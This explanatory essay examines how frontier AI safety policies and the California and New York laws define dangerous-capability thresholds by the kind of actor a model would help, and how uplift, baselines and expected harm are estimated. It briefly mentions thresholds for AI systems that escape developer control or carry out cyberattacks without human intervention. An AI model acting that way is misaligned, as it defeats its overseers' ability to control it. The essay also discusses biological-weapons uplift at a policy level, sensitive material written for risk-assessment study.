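# Defining Dangerous Capability Thresholds by Whom a Model Would Help: Novices, Experts, Groups and States

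## What a capability threshold says and why it names an actor

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or a law calls for stronger safeguards. Current thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. They mainly cover biological and chemical weapons, but also cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. Many of the weapons thresholds also describe whom the model would have to help, such as a person with an undergraduate science degree or a well-funded team of specialists.

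Developers wrote the first of these thresholds for themselves, in voluntary policies. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times; the current version is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. The other two most relevant documents here are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels called High and Critical, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

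Legislators acted later, with California's governor signing the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025 and New York's governor signing the RAISE Act that December. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, disclose how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report certain incidents. Davis Polk, another law firm, describes the same duty to publish in both states. So the legislators defined the kind of catastrophe in statute and left developers to write the detailed thresholds.

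When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must meet new conditions to keep building or releasing it. At OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons, the company must have security controls and protections against misuse in place before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and it has committed to halting further development until it has specified them. OpenAI first put a model at the Critical level on September 1, 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can still release models at this level. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, also at the Critical level for cyber, to subscribers and developers with the protections it had built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1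 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

For each of its levels, Google recommends how strongly a developer should guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Google's reviewers must also accept a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is tolerable, before general release. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

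### One sentence, five elements

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is a good example because its parts are easy to identify. A model reaches High if it enables novices to make a known biological or chemical threat by giving them help they could not otherwise have had. The threshold dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way, but the April 2025 text still applied in late October.

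| Element | OpenAI's wording | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Whose abilities form the starting point |
| Amount of help | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | How large a change counts |
| Task | "create known biological or chemical threats" | What the actor must be able to do at the end |
| Scale of harm | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Which outcomes are grave enough |
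| Baseline | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | What the help is compared with |

The sentence does not state the scale of harm. Instead, a footnote defines "severe harm" for the whole document. OpenAI uses the same novice sentence, almost word for word, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy California's law and the European Union's code of practice. There, severe harm includes anything above 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The two definitions differ by more than a factor of ten, which readers cannot tell from the sentence alone.

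Small differences in the task also matter. OpenAI's wording covers only creating a threat, while Anthropic asks whether people with basic technical backgrounds could "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. A model that helped a beginner with production but not with any later step would cross OpenAI's threshold but might not cross Anthropic's.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with a model than with the tools available without it. The baseline is the set of tools and help that the assessor assumes the actor already has. For a given actor and task, the simplest version is a subtraction:

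uplift = P(success with the model and the baseline tools) − P(success with the baseline tools alone)

Whether a model helps novices or experts more can depend on whether help is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing some task from 1% to 6%, and an expert's from 50% to 60%. The expert gains ten percentage points and the novice five, but the novice becomes six times as likely to succeed and the expert only 1.2 times. The three developers' threshold sentences don't specify which measure to use or how much help meets the threshold. OpenAI writes "meaningful", Anthropic writes "significantly help", and Google asks whether the uplift results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google's phrase is the closest to a quantity, because expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size, but Google gives no figure for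 it.

The developers also measure a model's added help against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited use of the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Google uses "a baseline without generative AI" for all its misuse thresholds, including the one for cyberattacks. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. It states no baseline for its threshold on people with basic technical backgrounds.

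In practice, OpenAI's and Google's baselines are much the same, with both covering search engines, textbooks, software and other people. Anthropic's baseline assumes the actor has more help, because the chatbots of 2023 could already explain a good deal of published science. If a new model helped a beginner only as much as a 2023 chatbot did, Google would count that help as uplift, but an assessor with a 2023 baseline would not. The choice probably matters less for the threshold where Anthropic uses the 2023 baseline, because that threshold concerns a model that can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which 2023 models clearly could not do.

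All three baselines stay fixed as models improve, which is useful and may be deliberate. If developers compared each new model with last year's, a series of small improvements could give a novice all the help they needed without any one model counting as a large step. Developers can still compare a model with its competitors when deciding whether to release it. If a Google model has crossed a threshold, Google may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker protections, so that its own release would add little risk. Anthropic allows a similar argument, which it calls marginal risk analysis, but when the argument plays a major part in a risk report, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. A model well above a fixed-baseline threshold can therefore still be released on the ground that competitors'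 models already pose similar risks.

### Changing only the actor

We can't do the subtraction without knowing whose chances are meant. This is the plainest reason to name an actor, and it becomes clear if we change the actor in OpenAI's threshold but keep the amount of help, task, scale of harm and baseline the same.

A model that patiently explains published science, answers follow-up questions and catches a beginner's mistakes may well exceed a threshold that names novices, because a beginner with 2021 tools would have had no such tutor. The same model falls below a threshold that names experts, because they already know the material. It falls further below one that names a state program, which employs people who could correct the model.

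A different model might summarize specialist literature in specialist terms and leave the reader to judge what applies. It might save a trained scientist months, but a novice could do next to nothing with its output. This model falls below the novice threshold and, if saving months counts as meaningful help, above the expert one. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework places such cases in its lowest tier for weapons, which includes models that provide "minor uplift" to experts and information that "requires expert interpretation to be actionable". The next tier begins with help for novices.

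In practice, thresholds that name different actors usually differ in other elements too. Between High and Critical, OpenAI moves from novices to experts and also from known threats to a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", so we learn little about the difference between novices and experts when a model reaches High but not Critical. Such a model might help an expert greatly with known threats and not at all with new ones. Similarly, when companies' thresholds seem to differ in the actors they name, the difference may be in tasks or baselines instead.

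OpenAI gives a second reason to name the actor when it explains how it chooses which risks to track. A risk must be "net new", meaning that without frontier AI, the outcome would not be possible with existing tools at that scale, for that cost or "by that threat actor". Governments have made known chemical and biological weapons before, but AI could enable a much less capable person to make them. A threshold that doesn't name an actor would not distinguish between these cases. The actor also affects which safeguards are appropriate. Google recommends a moderate level of protection for the weights of a model that crosses its weapons threshold, partly because the "low to medium resourced actors" it has in mind are unlikely to be able to steal them.

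Four classes of human actor recur in these documents, under various names. Novices have at most basic technical training in the relevant field, though the exact limit varies by document. Experts have advanced training and practical experience. Moderately resourced groups are organizations outside government with money, members and some trained staff. State programs are weapons or cyber operations that a government runs or funds. The AI system itself is a possible fifth actor. OpenAI already treats it as one in part of its Critical level for cyber, which a model can reach by finding and exploiting flaws "without human intervention".

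### Laws that name no recipient

According to California Assembly staff's analysis of SB 53, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of several roles. One is giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another is conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, describes in *California's SB 53* as criminal conduct or a cyberattack. The Forum also lists a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition specifies the help, the task and the scale of harm, but not who receives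 the help or the baseline for comparison.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended after its signing, now has the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two statutes by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

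This wording has advantages for a legislature. Nobody has to predict who the next attacker will be, and a developer cannot excuse a dangerous model by saying that most of its customers are professionals. A regulator can count deaths and dollars of damage. Assessors can also grade a model's answers against those of specialists, which is much cheaper than recruiting people and measuring what they can do with its help.

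But "expert-level" describes the quality of an answer, which is a poor guide to what anyone can do with it. An expert gains little from advice she could have given herself. A novice may receive excellent advice and still fail, because part of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. The words "materially contribute" imply some comparison, since a model that changed nothing would hardly have contributed, but they leave the baseline undefined. The definition works as a statement of which catastrophes a company must plan for, but to use it as a test, the company would have to choose its own actor and baseline.

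The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, uses categories of systemic risk. OpenAI's framework for meeting the Code describes the weapons category as the risk that a model makes attacks or accidents possible, for instance by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by greatly increasing the damage an attack could do. "Malicious actors" specifies motive but not skill. However, lower barriers matter mainly to people who could not attack before, while greater damage matters mainly when the attackers were already capable. The description therefore covers both beginners and government laboratories, without indicating which to test for first.

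OpenAI has since proposed a limit that doesn't refer to recipients or harms. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity describes only the model, so using it avoids arguments about novices, but it doesn't measure who could do what with the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

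When a company has to apply the broad legal wording to an actual model, it names actors again. OpenAI's weapons tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework run from novices to experts, although neither appears in the statutory definition that the tiers are meant to serve. The change is even clearer in its cyber tiers. In the Preparedness Framework, the High threshold for cyber is a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and the threshold does not specify whose operations. The governance framework keeps nearly the whole sentence and adds a recipient, "small organizations", but its tier table gives no headcount, budget or skill level for them.

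## Describing novices, experts, groups and states precisely enough to test

OpenAI's "small organizations" could mean a two-person consultancy or a criminal gang with forty members and its own servers. Anyone who tests a model against that phrase has to decide whom to recruit, how long to give them and what equipment to provide, and testers will make different choices. Whoever writes a threshold can prevent this by breaking the actor down into attributes and giving each one a value.

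*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes six attributes for describing threat actors: skill with AI models, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four tiers and the others have five. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time tiers from under a day to over six months. The organization tiers depend on structure as well as headcount. In the lowest, one to four people do all the work. Larger groups add informal leaders, then defined roles, then a central command. An institution of a hundred or more people can also keep its knowledge when members leave.

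Zhang treats the attributes separately because an actor can be strong on one and weak on another. A small cell of homegrown extremists might have little money or equipment but know the field well and have plenty of time. A rich amateur would be the opposite. Labelling both "moderate" would hide this difference, and they would need different tests.

Money and time, for example, affect how many attempts a test should allow. Zhang asks whether an evaluation should count a model as successful if it solves a problem once in five attempts or once in a hundred. Suppose a model solves some task in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then:

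P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^k

If each independent attempt with a model has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for five attempts and 87% for a hundred. But the extra attempts only help someone who can pick out a right answer from about 98 wrong ones. For a beginner who can't, the chance of ending up with a right answer stays close to 2%, however much time and money they have. So a tester who knows only the actor's budget can't choose between five attempts and a hundred.

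Multiplying Zhang's tiers together gives 12,500 possible profiles, far too many to test. The familiar classes are shorthand for a few of them.

| Attribute | Novice | Expert | Moderately resourced group | State program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | At most an undergraduate science degree | A PhD or similar in the field | Some members or advisers with PhDs | Specialists in every field the program needs |
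| Tacit knowledge | Little; can perhaps follow a written procedure | Works and solves problems independently | Uneven, and dependent on a few people | Held by permanent teams that train new staff |
| Money | Under $50,000 | Under $50,000, unless an employer pays | $50,000 to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | Six months or more | Years |
| Equipment | What anyone can buy or use | Restricted equipment, through an employer | Its own dedicated equipment | Large permanent facilities |
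| Team size and organization | One to four people | One to four people | About 12 to 30, with defined roles | 100 or more, with lasting institutional memory |

No developer's policy supplies all these values. The credentials broadly follow the developers' wording, and most of the other entries follow Zhang's tiers, though the tiers match the classes only approximately. The four classes in the table don't form a single ranking. An expert working alone differs from a novice mainly in knowledge and access to equipment, and may know more than anyone in a well-funded group. A group with millions of dollars and no trained members doesn't fit any column.

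### Where the wordings in force are vague

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold and OpenAI's High threshold both specify education but not money, time or equipment, and they define education differently. Anthropic gives undergraduate STEM degrees (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) as its example of a basic technical background, while OpenAI requires the background to be relevant. A civil engineer fits Anthropic's example, but she counts under OpenAI's wording only if civil engineering is relevant to making a biological or chemical weapon, which it mostly isn't. A laboratory technician without a degree clearly has a relevant background under OpenAI's wording. He probably counts under Anthropic's too, since the degree is only an example, but a tester who recruited by degree would exclude him.

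Neither wording specifies whether the actor has ever worked in a laboratory. Two people with the same biology degree can have very different amounts of laboratory experience, and that difference may matter more than the degree.

Anthropic's upper weapons threshold concerns a "well-resourced team", and a footnote gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs "from top-tier international programs". This is more specific than most of the industry's wording, but it leaves open how many PhDs there are, in which fields, and whether they belong to the team or only advise it. "Millions" could mean $2 million or $90 million. The footnote also sets no time limit, and a team with ten years can recover from many more failures than a team with one. Anthropic adds that it has in mind teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors", which requires the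 assessor to know what real teams look like.

Anthropic has also changed how it describes the teams' resources. The April 2026 version that Zhang quotes gave the example of "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic revised the threshold in May, and the current text says "well-resourced". Without the earlier text's figures, it's hard to know whether Anthropic changed the threshold or only its wording.

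Other companies are less specific. Zhang surveyed the policies of twelve developers in April 2026 and found that three, Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, described no actor for either weapons or cyberattacks. For weapons, Amazon describes the actor as "a non-subject matter expert", which covers almost everyone. The startup Magic came closest to a full profile in a 2024 threshold for cyberattacks, which described an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing.

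### People who fall between classes

"Expert" is the least consistently defined of these terms. OpenAI's Critical threshold for weapons mentions an expert but doesn't define the term. Microsoft's definition requires PhD-level education in related fields. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons programs, uses a stricter definition, summarized by Zhang. In her scheme, a novice has a general education and no specific or practical expertise. A sub-expert has advanced knowledge of a discipline but no practical experience of weapons development, and an expert has both the knowledge and the experience. A microbiologist with a new doctorate would therefore be an expert under Microsoft's definition but a sub-expert under Ouagrham-Gormley's.

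The bar for an "expert" can also be much lower. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on model testing, compares models with laboratory "experts" who need only a relevant first degree and some laboratory experience. Someone with a biology degree and a year in a laboratory meets that definition, but could also fall under Anthropic's "basic technical backgrounds". A model reported to "outperform experts" may therefore have outperformed people whom a threshold treats as beginners.

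A graduate student in chemistry who has spent three years in the laboratory but has never worked with microbes has more training than Anthropic's example for the lower threshold, but is far from the "world-leading specialists" in the upper one. She is also more skilled than OpenAI's novice, but OpenAI didn't define "expert", so it is unclear whether she is one. A model that could help her make a known biological agent, but couldn't help an undergraduate enough to succeed, would not meet OpenAI's High threshold, which names novices. It also would not meet the part of Critical that names experts, because that part requires a novel threat.

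A model may help such people most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It adds that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. The reasoning is plausible and matches the arithmetic of repeated attempts above, but the review presents it as a possibility, not a measured result.

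OpenAI and Anthropic both count people with some university science training as novices. If such people do better with a model's help than complete beginners do, testing only beginners will understate what novices can do. A cautious assessor would recruit the most highly trained people who still count as novices, because if they fail with the model's help, those with less training probably will too. Their uplift could still be smaller than a beginner's, since they can do more without the model, so the assessor would need a comparison group with the same training but no access to it.

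### RAND's scale of operational capacity

Computer security has a more exact vocabulary for attackers. RAND, a US research organization, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and sorted attacks into five levels of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied the same levels to the theft of research ideas. Each level covers operations that are roughly comparable to, or weaker than, this description:

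| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Existing infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal tools, no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has access instead |
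| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the best institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

The OC levels describe operations, so one organization can appear at several of them. A capable hacker group is at OC2 when it sends out untargeted attacks, even if it could do better. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, but they save OC5 for a handful of priorities. The actor classes in weapons thresholds, such as "state program", describe who the actor is but not how much of its capacity it would commit to a project.

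RAND put funding, expertise, staff and access on a single scale so that a developer could match an attacker to a set of protections, which it calls a security level. The scale is easy to use, but it groups some very different attackers together. OC3 includes both a gang of ten professionals and a disgruntled employee who has little money and already works inside the building. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the defenses differ. The grouping would work poorly for a capability threshold, because a model that helps the gang find security flaws might do nothing for the employee.

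The budgets need careful interpretation at the upper levels. States reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so, as RAND points out, one more operation costs them far less than building the capability from nothing. A $10 million ceiling therefore understates the resources behind an OC4 attack. States' spending also varies enormously. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, while the US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for 2020. The experts RAND consulted agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers could do than about the lower three levels.

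RAND's OC scale measures skill at breaking into computers. Ten professional hackers rated OC3 may know no biology, while a senior virologist may rate only OC1. A developer worried about weapons therefore has to rate each actor both on what they could do with the model and on whether they could steal it. Google already combines the two ratings by treating the actors in its weapons threshold as unlikely to steal the model. Its September 2025 framework, as Zhang quotes it, used OC3 groups as the yardstick.

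### How much of a skill can a model put into words?

Tacit knowledge has caused more argument than any other row in the table of actors. Whether a model can supply it determines whether a novice with a chatbot starts to resemble an expert or remains a novice, however good the answers are.

Kathleen Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley, who both study biological weapons programs, believe that hands-on skill and organization are the main barrier. On this view, a written procedure leaves out much of what makes it work, and people learn the rest by working beside someone who can already do it. Zhang reports that Ouagrham-Gormley considers this tacit knowledge a binding constraint on weapons development programs. A program therefore has to keep skilled people together long enough to teach one another, which takes more than money. If this view is correct, a model that explains published science would help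 with a lesser barrier.

The argument gives a good reason not to equate knowledge with capability, but it rests on history from before interactive AI. Unlike a document, a model can answer questions and, increasingly, notice mistakes. The failure of documents to transfer a skill is therefore only weak evidence that a model would fail too. The argument about organization is also stronger for a large program than for a small group with modest aims, because the small group has fewer people to coordinate.

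By late 2024, skeptics about AI were making a narrower argument. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that getting information from the models of that time did not meaningfully raise the risk of an attack compared with having internet access, and that information is only one part of a series of steps that ends in physical work.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge are flawed. They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive, and scientists who have documented the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these cases, they listed elements that make technical projects succeed and that a language model can describe. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus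 from synthetic DNA, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users toward biological weapons.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes do skilled work without a teacher. But it is a single success, so it doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed, and making an explosive is a different task from growing a virus. It is also weak evidence about AI, because the attack took place in 2011, before chatbots could have helped. If the attacker succeeded with the tools of his day, the barrier was lower than Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley suppose, but his success belongs in the baseline against which a model's help is measured. The dialogues are more direct evidence about AI, but they show only that a model can give the steps correctly, not that a reader could carry them out.

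Part of the disagreement comes from treating tacit knowledge as one thing. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three forms, which Zhang uses to define tiers of expertise. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, such as a trick known only to one laboratory. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like a steady hand. Communal tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group that shares standards and habits. A model trained on enough text, or on the advice of specialists, could plausibly supply the weak form, but it is much less able to supply the other two.

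This matters when developers report that their models have tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Some questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, and others to anyone who hasn't tried the procedure. All the models tested beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert's score of 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Those models are now old, but the format still has the same limitation. If the right answer fits in a multiple-choice option, someone has written it down, so the test can measure only the weak form of tacit knowledge. The gap between 63% and 80% may only reflect individual errors canceling out, but it also fits the view that part of expertise is spread across a group.

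Newer evidence supports each side of the debate, but on different forms of tacit knowledge. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an international expert review, cites a study in which models troubleshot virology procedures better than 94% of the experts tested, drawing on knowledge that virologists consider rare. It also notes significant debate over whether current systems would substantially help realistic attackers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models often raised novices to expert level or above, and inferred that they may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge that Ouagrham-Gormley described. All its tasks took place on a computer, so it did not test manual laboratory skill.

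*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial in a physical laboratory, reports that participants with and without AI models both rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The researchers suggest that demonstration may convey skills such as sterile technique better than text does. This is some evidence against Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley, since a video is not an apprenticeship. It is stronger evidence against large uplift from the models of 2025, because novices had YouTube before chatbots.

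But models no longer communicate only by text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and troubleshoot by video and audio in real time. A system that watches someone work and corrects them is closer to a teacher than a written answer or a recorded demonstration is. How much it helps an untrained person is an open question. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still counted limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts, while acknowledging the argument that others have overstated them.

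The dispute matters less for the chemistry graduate student. She already has hands-on skills and knows how a laboratory works. She mostly lacks the written and nearly written knowledge of a neighboring field, which is the kind models convey best. Someone who accepts most of Ouagrham-Gormley's argument could still expect a model to help the student considerably. The two sides disagree most about the undergraduate who has never done laboratory work, the person the lower thresholds refer to.

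## Estimating which actors add the most risk

Suppose a developer knew exactly how much a model helps the undergraduate and how much it helps the chemistry graduate student. It still couldn't say which of them a threshold should name. That also depends on how many people like them exist, how many would ever attempt an attack, and how many deaths would follow if they succeeded. Risk analysts multiply these quantities together. For one class of actor over one year:

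added expected harm = number of actors × chance that any one of them attempts an attack that year × rise in the chance of success × harm if the attack succeeds

Uplift is the chance of success with the model minus the chance without it. Expected harm is an average over possible futures, so 90 expected deaths a year could mean a 0.9% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, with no deaths in almost all years.

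Several recent papers use a shorter version. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) multiplies the rate of attempts, the chance of success and the severity, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does much the same with the yearly number of attacks. Both combine the number of actors and their willingness to try into one frequency. That is enough to estimate total risk, but someone setting thresholds needs to know whether one attempt a year comes from a million novices or a handful of organized groups.

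The formula also assumes that a model changes only the chance of success. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* considers whether help with planning might encourage more people to try, and whether easier coordination between groups might make their attacks worse. If a model changes more than one term, an assessor has to calculate the whole product with and without the model, then subtract.

### What analysts know about each term

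The number of actors is the easiest term to estimate, at least for individuals. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI, estimates that the people who could afford a small laboratory include about 150,000 with PhDs in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, and 200 million others. Its ranges for the two larger classes run from about half to twice the central figure. Groups and state programs are harder to count because the ones that matter most try to stay hidden.

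Nobody has a good estimate of how often people attempt an attack. Righetti estimated the rate for STEM graduates. Past cases of people seeking such weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, while attempts on the lives of US presidents, his comparison for rare political violence, suggested 0.1. Forecasters' survey answers ranged from 0.01 to 100, and he suspected that some of them had misread the question. He settled on 0.03. The public record also misses plots that police stopped quietly or people abandoned. Public sources suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving the poison ricin, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people intending to use it is above ten.

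Most of the evidence on actors' chances of success is expert opinion. Righetti cites a 2024 study by Rose and colleagues in which 12 experts estimated the chances of different actors making a pandemic pathogen without new AI help. They gave novices 0–5%, highly skilled individuals 55–75% and somewhat capable groups 40–50%. On these estimates, a model could add at most 45 percentage points to a highly skilled individual's chance of success, but up to 95–100 points to a novice's.

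How much a novice gains from a model also depends on how long they keep trying. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). According to Righetti's summary, the median answer gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of making a known virus after three months of work and a 7% chance after a year. But respondents expected only about 5% of those who started in earnest to last a year. A model that helped only the most patient people would therefore add little risk. To have a large effect, it would have to speed up beginners in their first few months.

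*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that very large uplift at the information stages of an attack may barely change the overall chance of success while the physical stages remain hard, because the overall chance is the product of the chances of passing each stage. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of passing an information stage and a 1% chance of passing a physical stage, which gives an overall chance of 0.2%. If a model raises the chance of passing the information stage to 80%, the overall chance rises fourfold, but only to 0.8%. Uplift is difficult to measure even at one stage. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) listed uncertain biological data, variation between settings and tacit knowledge as obstacles to measuring uplift or setting a credible baseline.

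The last term, harm, has the most useful data, but only for natural disease. Righetti used past epidemics to estimate that a deliberate one would kill about 2.5 million people on average, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. For attacks in general, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that past studies of chemical and biological terrorism found that an attack ten times as deadly is about three times as rare, so the larger attacks contribute about three times as many expected deaths. If this pattern holds, rare and very large attacks account for most of the expected harm. But the pattern comes from much smaller attacks than those people fear most, and the paper calls its own extrapolation naive.

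### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this table are all invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Class | Actors | Chance that each attempts in a year | Rise in chance of success | Deaths per success | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.009 | 10,000 | 90 |
| Groups | 50 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 100,000 | 4,000 |
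| States | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |

A million novices together make one attempt a year, and the model raises that attempt's chance of success by 0.9 percentage points. The 50 groups together make one attempt every two years, and the ten states make one every hundred years. States add far more risk than novices because each success by a state kills a thousand times as many people. A developer who believed these numbers would put most of its effort into detecting help for state programs.

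Suppose a novice's success would kill 1,000,000 people instead of 10,000, perhaps because the weapon is a disease that spreads, and states are a tenth as likely as before to use such a weapon. The figures become 9,000 for novices, 4,000 for groups and 1,000 for states, so the order reverses. With only the first change, states still lead with 10,000, just ahead of novices, and with only the second, groups lead.

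Neither change is extreme given how widely the estimates above vary. The hundredfold change in novices' harm is as wide as Righetti's range for deaths in a deliberate epidemic, and the tenfold change in states' attempts is much smaller than the spread in the forecasters' answers about individuals.

Changes in willingness can add harm even if a model's help stays the same. Suppose the novices in the table succeed 0.1% of the time without the model and 1% of the time with it. If news of the model also doubles the number of attempts from one a year to two, the added expected deaths rise from 90 to 190. They more than double because the second attempt would not have happened without the model, so all of its expected deaths count as added.

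### Numbers, capability or intent

A tenfold change in any term changes the product tenfold, so no term is inherently more important than the others. People who disagree about which class is most dangerous are disagreeing about which term differs most between classes. In the first version of the example, novices outnumber states by 100,000 to one, but each state is a thousand times more likely to attempt an attack, gains about 11 times as much from the model, and kills a thousand times as many people when it succeeds.

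Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known advocate of the view that the number of capable actors matters most. He has argued that once scientists identify a virus that could cause a pandemic and publish its genome, thousands of people will be able to make it. Because a disease spreads by itself, an epidemic can grow just as large whoever starts it, whereas a bomb's damage depends on what its maker could afford. If that is right, the harm from a successful attack is nearly the same for every class of actor able to carry one out, and the largest class adds the most risk.

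Righetti reports that Esvelt supported this view by estimating that more than 500 people with the necessary skills earn US doctorates each year. Esvelt counted about 20 years of graduates, which gives over 10,000 people in the United States alone. Righetti's own estimate is about 3,000 a year, because he included people who could acquire the skills with practice.

But Esvelt was counting trained experts who, in his view, needed little help. If he is right, a model would barely raise their chance of success, so they would contribute little to the *added* harm. The argument supports a threshold for novices only if a model could give the same ability to some of the 20 million people with STEM degrees.

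Critics doubt that ability spreads so easily. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 article, lists as one of its "myths" the claim that the growth of amateur biology could supply bioterrorists with knowledge, tools and equipment. Scholars who emphasize tacit knowledge would add that many people who look capable on paper would fail in practice.

The competing view is that the most capable actors add the most risk, because states and skilled teams can do the most damage and are the most likely to complete a long project. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled a biological attack as a chain of steps that an actor must complete in order. According to the abstract, they concluded that a powerful actor would be more likely to cause an event, although weaker actors are far more numerous. Montague (2023), in a reply, describes their paper as finding the opposite,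 that the many weak actors make up most of the danger.

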